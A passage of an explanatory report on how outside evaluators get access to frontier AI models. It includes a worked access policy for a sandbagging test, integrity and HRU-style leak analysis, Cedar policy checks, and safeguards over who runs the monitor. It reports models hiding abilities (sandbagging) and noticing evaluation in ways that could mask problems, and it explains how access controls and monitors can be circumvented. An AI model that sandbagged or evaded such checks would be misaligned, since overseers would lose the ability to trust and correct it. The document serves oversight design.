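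Problems can also disappear before the usual test begins. In one study that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being evaluated in 2 per cent of cases early in a stretch of training and in more than 20 per cent later. If further training teaches a model to stop writing such thoughts down, the version meant for release may show no sign of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted a narrower arrangement from OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes that arrangement as having "scoped rules of access".

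The best reply is that evaluators can't list everything they will need on the first day, but they can usually say what they need next. The earlier definition of least privilege applies to a claim $C$, and "something may be wrong somewhere" is too vague to be one. Suppose the activation analyst in the sandbagging test finds an odd pattern at layer 20 that is missing from last month's checkpoint. The evaluator can then state the claim "The model began to sandbag during the last month of training" and work out which checkpoints and training records would test it.

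**Staged escalation** turns this into a procedure. The evaluator starts with a minimal grant $G_1$ for the first claim. When a finding suggests a new claim, the evaluator records the finding and asks for a minimal grant $G_2$ to test it. The developer records its decision and its reasons. Rights that have served their purpose end, but the evaluator still has what it learned from them, so at stage $k$ the developer has to judge the exposure from

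$$\mathrm{cl}(G_1 \cup G_2 \cup \dots \cup G_k)$$

and not from the newest grant alone. This formulation is new. The request process comes from Charnock and colleagues, who also recommend that the developer grant each request unless it has a specific reason not to, and share that reason with the evaluator.

OpenAI has already extended an investigation in roughly this way. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on site examining the Hugging Face incident but spent six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so that the two organisations could clear up questions and address gaps in earlier drafts. They also asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly.

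The weakness of staged escalation is that the developer usually decides each request, even when evidence against the developer prompted it. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has two protections. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is separate from the managers who refused, but it is still part of the organisation under assessment.

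Publishing refusals doesn't help with delay. If each decision took five working days and each request depended on the previous finding, waiting for decisions on six requests would take up all 30 working days of the six-week pilot. Requests also show the developer what the evaluator is investigating. And an evaluator can't request a dataset it doesn't know exists, though the developer could reduce this problem by providing an index of its checkpoints, datasets and safety documents at the start, without their contents.

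Access like METR's at Anthropic avoids most of these difficulties for anything the risk-assessment team can already open. It seems the better choice for open-ended searches, though it shows six outsiders a lot of material that will turn out to be irrelevant. Such searches mostly need broad read access, so the developer can still require a separate request before anyone fine-tunes a model, changes a live system or takes data away. Staged escalation is less of a disadvantage for a defined question such as the sandbagging test, provided that the developer answers within a day or two and someone else can overrule it.

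### Doubts about the new arrangements

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises the assessors' "very narrow scopes". Von Arx says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

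Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might deter a worried engineer from writing. Charnock and colleagues expect informal conversations to bring out concerns that staff haven't raised with management, so these conversations are valuable to an evaluator but uncomfortable for a company.

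Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on embedded evaluations, said the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, welcomes the agreements and considers the four assessors good choices, but thinks the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

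The evaluators' independence is also in doubt, because each company chooses its own. OpenAI even approves the individuals Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, so the arrangement is not ideal.

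A long stay carries the risk that evaluators grow close to the people they work beside. This risk is greater for METR's ongoing place at Anthropic than for a six-week pilot. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff and making them wait before joining the developer or a competitor. Similarly, some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotation is difficult when few people can do the work and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. An easier safeguard is for colleagues who don't work inside the company to review the findings periodically.

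Even an independent evaluator with wide access may not learn much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far more than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

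Access to non-public data can still change an evaluator's conclusions. After studying such data for its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public report alone would have given METR much less evidence for that view.

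Developers have reasons for caution beyond keeping their methods secret. Evaluators working on site may overhear unrelated conversations, which no permission system controls. Hosting them takes time from engineers, security staff and lawyers. A court may also order the developer to disclose their notes. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, a US bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk of embarrassing findings, since evaluations are meant to uncover problems. But while these arrangements remain voluntary, a developer that hosts evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that a rival can avoid by refusing. A law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would remove that disadvantage.

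## A complete access policy for one evaluation, and how to check it

Each rule described so far closes one gap, so an evaluation needs all of them in a single policy that a server can apply. The policy below combines them for the sandbagging test. It is a new example with invented figures, and no developer or evaluator has used it.

### The policy

The evaluation tests the claim that the model, candidate-3, hides no ability in hacking or any other subject. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, probes gave raised scores on one of two sandbagging models, and fine-tuning exposed the other. The smallest sufficient grant of access therefore probably includes both probing and fine-tuning.

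A request $q$ comes from a person or AI agent $s$, who asks to perform an operation on an object. The server allows it if some permit in the set $G$ covers it and it meets every limit in the set $L$:

$$\text{allow}(q) \iff (\exists\, g \in G : g \text{ covers } q) \;\wedge\; (\forall\, \ell \in L : q \text{ meets } \ell).$$

| Permit | Who | Operation | Object | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Analyst, and agents holding a narrower token from the analyst | Get scores from the agreed probes, rounded to 4 bits | Candidate-3, layers 20 to 40, on 400 test prompts and 400 ordinary ones | 12 June |
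| G2 | Tester | Fine-tune on the agreed solved challenges with the ordinary loss | Candidate-3, a comparison model, and checkpoints made from either | 20 June |
| G3 | Tester, and agents holding a narrower token from the tester | Sample, with control over the whole prompt | The same checkpoints, connected only to a simulated network | 30 June |
| G4 | Lead | Read the results and ask for more rights | This evaluation | 30 June |

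The limits apply to every permit:

- L1: At most 2 megabytes of scores and 10 megabytes of text leave the protected environment. That is enough for complete scores at five layers and about 4.7 million tokens of text.
- L2: No checkpoint is more than 160 training steps from the developer's original, and the tester makes at most 20 checkpoints.
- L3: The request respects the labels in the next table.
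- L4: The person, or the person responsible for the agent, has logged in within the past hour and is on the developer's clearance list.
- L5: Nobody at the evaluator copies weights.

| Object | Owner | Who at the evaluator may read it | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of candidate-3 | Developer | Nobody | production |
| Test prompts and solved challenges | Evaluator | Lead, analyst, tester | test |
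| Probe scores | Both | Lead, analyst | test |
| Weights of the fine-tuned checkpoints | Both | Nobody | test |
| Text from any checkpoint | Both | Lead, tester | test |
| Draft report | Both | Lead | test |

Some duties continue after access ends. The developer deletes the fine-tuned checkpoints by 7 July but keeps the two original models until the end of the year so the two sides can repeat a disputed run. The evaluator deletes the exported scores and text by 30 July, except for passages in the report, and keeps its training examples and settings. The report follows the release rule proposed earlier.

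The lead can escalate a request that the server would otherwise refuse:

$$\text{escalate}(q) \iff \neg\,\text{allow}(q) \,\wedge\, s = \text{lead} \,\wedge\, q \text{ cites a finding and a claim to test.}$$

The developer has two working days to answer, and judges the exposure from everything it has granted so far. The contract also sets a ceiling, $G_{\max}$, on what an outside referee may grant if the developer refuses or doesn't reply. Copying weights is above the ceiling. The server refuses every request that it can neither allow nor escalate.

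### Three requests

At 14:05 on 3 June, the analyst's agent requests one probe's scores at layer 20 on a test prompt of 1,000 tokens. G1 covers the request, the agent's token is valid until 14:10, and the analyst logged in half an hour ago. The server returns the scores, which take up 500 bytes, and adds that amount to the running total for L1.

On 8 June, the tester asks to train a checkpoint for 20 more steps. G2 covers this request too, but the server refuses it because the checkpoint is already 150 steps from candidate-3 and the run would break L2. The tester can start again from candidate-3 or ask for a run of ten steps.

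On 10 June, the lead asks for probe scores on candidate-2, the checkpoint from a month earlier. No permit covers candidate-2. The lead cites an odd pattern at layer 20 and a new claim that the model began to sandbag during the last month of training, so the server sends the request to the developer. Scores from both checkpoints would show how a month of training changed the model along one direction in its activations, which neither set shows alone. The developer accepts this for the same 800 prompts, and both sides sign a new permit that expires on 20 June. The extra scores use 0.4 megabytes of the existing limit.

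### Keeping altered models out of production

Secrecy labels alone would let the tester's software overwrite candidate-3 with a fine-tuned version, because the Bell–LaPadula rules allow writing to a file with the same label. In 1977 Ken Biba proposed rules to protect data from improper changes. The influential version, according to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, is Bell–LaPadula turned upside down. If $\omega$ is an integrity level, a program $s$ may

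$$\text{read } o \text{ only if } \omega(s) \le \omega(o), \qquad \text{write } o \text{ only if } \omega(o) \le \omega(s).$$

The policy has two levels, with "production" above "test". A fine-tuning job runs at the test level, so it can read candidate-3 but can't change it. The program that releases models to customers runs at the production level, so it can't load a fine-tuned checkpoint. Copying the checkpoint to a new file wouldn't help, because a program that can read the checkpoint must be at the test level, and so must anything it writes. For the same reason, text from a fine-tuned checkpoint can't enter the training data of a later product.

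Secrecy and integrity need separate labels. Ray (2018) points out that if one label serves for both, the two sets of rules conflict and information can't move between levels. A fine-tuned checkpoint, for example, needs strict secrecy because it may have no safeguards, but it has low integrity because an outsider changed it.

The integrity rules still depend on trustworthy programs at the production level. Purdue University's *Integrity* notes that a program can add bad data without reading anything, although it can't leak a secret it hasn't read. The rules are also too strict in one respect, because they stop production programs from using the evaluator's test-level findings to repair candidate-3. A named person at the developer therefore has to review each finding and approve it for production use.

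The evaluator also needs proof of which model it tested. Before the test, the developer computes a hash of candidate-3's weights and both sides record it in the policy. The server attaches the hash of the responding checkpoint to every result, and the developer publishes the hash of the model it releases. Attestation can confirm these hashes if the models run in an enclave, but on an ordinary server the evaluator has to trust the developer to report them correctly.

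If the developer compresses the model slightly before release, the hashes won't match, and the evaluator will have to repeat enough of the test to find out whether the difference matters.

### Permitted steps that lead to a forbidden right

A server can easily check one request, but predicting where a series of permitted requests could lead is harder, because some requests change the permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes such changes as commands on an access matrix. A command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns.

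A command **leaks** a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. A matrix is **safe** for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Adding a right and immediately deleting it within a command still counts as a leak, because a program could have copied the data in between.

Every useful system leaks some rights in this sense, since owners share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out trusted people and asking what everyone else could do. The developer can always hand over the weights of candidate-3, so the safety question is whether the evaluator's staff could get them without the developer deciding to share them.

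Consider two rules written in the paper's notation:

```
command FINE_TUNE(person, old, new)
  if fine-tune in (person, old)
  then create object new
       enter own into (person, new)
end

command CONFER_copy(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter copy into (friend, file)
end
```

Under the first rule, whoever creates a checkpoint owns it. Under the second, owners may let anyone, including themselves, copy what they own. Many file systems work this way. But the tester may fine-tune candidate-3 and not copy it. With these rules, the tester can train it for one step, become the owner of the result and grant themselves the right to copy it. One training step barely changes a model, so the tester can leave with something very close to candidate-3.

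The cell for copying candidate-3 itself stays empty throughout, so checking only that cell would reveal nothing wrong. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li distinguish several versions of the safety question, including whether a right can reach one particular cell and whether it can reach any new cell. Checking this policy requires the broader version, because the dangerous object doesn't exist when the test begins.

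The repair is to give each new checkpoint to the owner of the old one:

```
command FINE_TUNE(person, owner, old, new)
  if fine-tune in (person, old) and own in (owner, old)
  then create object new
       enter own into (owner, new)
       enter sample into (person, new)
       enter fine-tune into (person, new)
end
```

At the start, only the developer owns any checkpoints. Ownership of each new checkpoint goes to someone who already owns one, so the developer owns every checkpoint, including any the tester makes. Only an owner can grant the right to copy. If creating checkpoints and granting this right are the only two commands, the evaluator's staff can never get the right unless the developer grants it.

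That proof took a few lines, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every policy. They proved this by making a matrix simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape. Each row stands for a cell of the tape, and rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question stays undecidable even if commands never remove anything.

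Restricted systems are easier to check. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though Tripunitara and Li later corrected part of the proof, which wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. The repaired command makes four changes, so the algorithm doesn't cover it. If no command creates rows or columns, the question is decidable but can take impractically long to answer. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes a system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

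The developer can take a shortcut when checking the policy above because L2 allows only 20 new checkpoints. It can set up 20 empty columns in advance, so no command has to create one. A program then starts with the rights people have, adds every right that any command could give them, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The program leaves out grants that the developer would have to make itself, and it ignores deletions. Ignoring deletions can only overestimate what people could obtain, because commands in this model never require a right to be absent. If "copy" doesn't appear in the evaluator's rows, the policy is safe for that right. A computer would check a matrix this small in a fraction of a second.

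### Checking a policy with software

Amazon's policy language is called Cedar, like one of the sandbagging models, but the two are unrelated. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed it so that software could analyse policies as well as apply them. G1 and L5 might look partly like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"analysts",
  action == Action::"getScore",
  resource == Checkpoint::"candidate-3"
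) when {
  context.layer >= 20 && context.layer <= 40
};

forbid (
  principal in Team::"evaluator",
  action == Action::"copyWeights",
  resource
);
```

Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit". The order of the rules makes no difference. In tests modelled on file sharing and code hosting, a typical decision took between 4 and 11 microseconds, so checking every request would add almost nothing to the time a large model takes to answer.

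The analysis tool translates a policy into a logical formula, and a program called a solver searches for a request that would break a stated property. This covers every possible request, whereas ordinary testing covers only the examples someone thought of. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing service splits one complicated rule into three simpler ones. The tool finds that the new version, which looks equivalent, is stricter because a rule blocking access to private photos also blocks their owners. Someone could easily make the same mistake here by forbidding everyone to sample models without safeguards, which would also block the tester.

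*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves five such analyses correct, assuming that the solver works properly. They check whether a policy allows everything, whether it allows nothing, whether one policy allows everything another does, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies have no allowed request in common. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, and a typical query took less than a tenth of a second. The tools are open source, so after the lead's request about candidate-2, each side could separately compare the old and new policies to confirm that the new one adds only those probe scores.

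These tools analyse the rules but not the program around them. In Cedar's demonstration to-do list application, the code makes whoever creates a list its owner, and a policy lets owners do anything with their lists. That is harmless for to-do lists, but the same pattern let the tester copy a fine-tuned model. Because the application's code assigns ownership, analysing the policy alone wouldn't reveal the leak. The developer would have to model that step separately, as in the commands above.

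Cedar also relies on the application for facts such as the time or the layer requested. If the server reports the wrong layer, Cedar will apply its rules correctly to the wrong layer. METR found a flaw of this kind in Anthropic's monitoring. Cedar's rules can't change data, so the server also has to keep a running total of the bytes for L1 and supply it with each request.

The most serious omission is information that people infer from permitted outputs. Cedar can confirm that no rule lets the evaluator read weights, but it can't detect combinations like the one in the toy model, where editing activations and reading logits revealed the weights. The developer can add known inferences to the safety check as extra commands, such as "if the evaluator's staff can edit the last activation and read logits, enter 'read last-layer weights'". This catches only combinations someone has already discovered,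 so the developer has to rely on the egress limit for the others.

AI agents add indirect routes. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if they can exchange messages, provided the possible impact passes a chosen threshold. Parisel also warns about agents that have no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others. A check of who can read the probe scores would miss such an agent, so in this policy only people may approve requests.

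### Who runs the monitor

All of this assumes that the reference monitor applies the agreed policy. The developer normally runs the monitor and is also the party being tested. The developer could change a rule, delay an awkward request or read the evaluator's questions in the log.

**Separation of duties** means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The developer could have its security team run the monitor and exclude anyone who trained candidate-3 or whose bonus depends on its release. The division can also apply to each request separately, so that a security engineer could approve one fine-tuning run and start another, but could not do both for the same run.

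An internal audit team could check that the division works. Gomez and colleagues propose that such a team report directly to the board, and they include access controls and logs among the things it could examine. Using the company's own staff exposes fewer secrets, but hiring an outside firm raises fewer doubts about independence. Either way, separation within the company protects mainly against a dishonest employee or manager. It protects less if the whole company would benefit from a favourable result, because the board would benefit too.

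With **two-party approval**, neither side can change the policy alone. The double-blind test of a Gemini model applied the same principle to programs. Two-party approval works well against unwanted changes, but it gives each side a veto, so a developer could avoid a finding by not approving the next request.

The policy should therefore require both signatures to add a right but let either side suspend access at once, for example if a laptop is stolen or test questions leak. The developer could misuse this power to stop a test after a bad result. The release rule discourages this, because the evaluator may announce that the developer stopped the test.

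An **outside key-holder**, such as the referee from the escalation rule, can break a deadlock. The server would accept a new permit signed by the evaluator and the referee, as long as it stayed below $G_{\max}$. The developer agrees to that ceiling before the test, so the referee never grants anything the developer hasn't accepted in principle.

The developer can program its own server to ignore the referee's signature, so a signature requirement on that server depends on the developer keeping its word. The requirement is easier to enforce if the weights are encrypted and the monitor runs in an enclave on someone else's machine. The key-holder would then release the decryption key only after attestation showed that the enclave was running the agreed monitor.

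| Arrangement | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | One employee changing a rule or approving their own request | The company acting together against the evaluator |
| Two-party approval | Either side adding rights or changing a rule alone | Either side blocking the work |
| Outside key-holder | A veto on requests below the ceiling | The key-holder siding with one party, or losing the key to a thief |

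For the sandbagging test, two-party approval of the policy and a referee for disputes seem worth the effort even without an enclave. They need a contract, signing keys and one person both sides trust. Separation of duties is also worth having, but the evaluator can't easily verify it from outside.

The evaluator can at least make secret changes easier to detect. The server can keep a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, and send the latest hash to the evaluator and the referee every evening. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entries, but if the developer later alters or deletes one, the log will no longer match the hashes the others hold. The referee can then compare the log with the policy in force on each day and ask about discrepancies, such as why the server refused a request on 8 June that the policy allowed. The log can't reveal the loss of requests that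 never reached it, so the evaluator should keep its own list of what it asked for and when.
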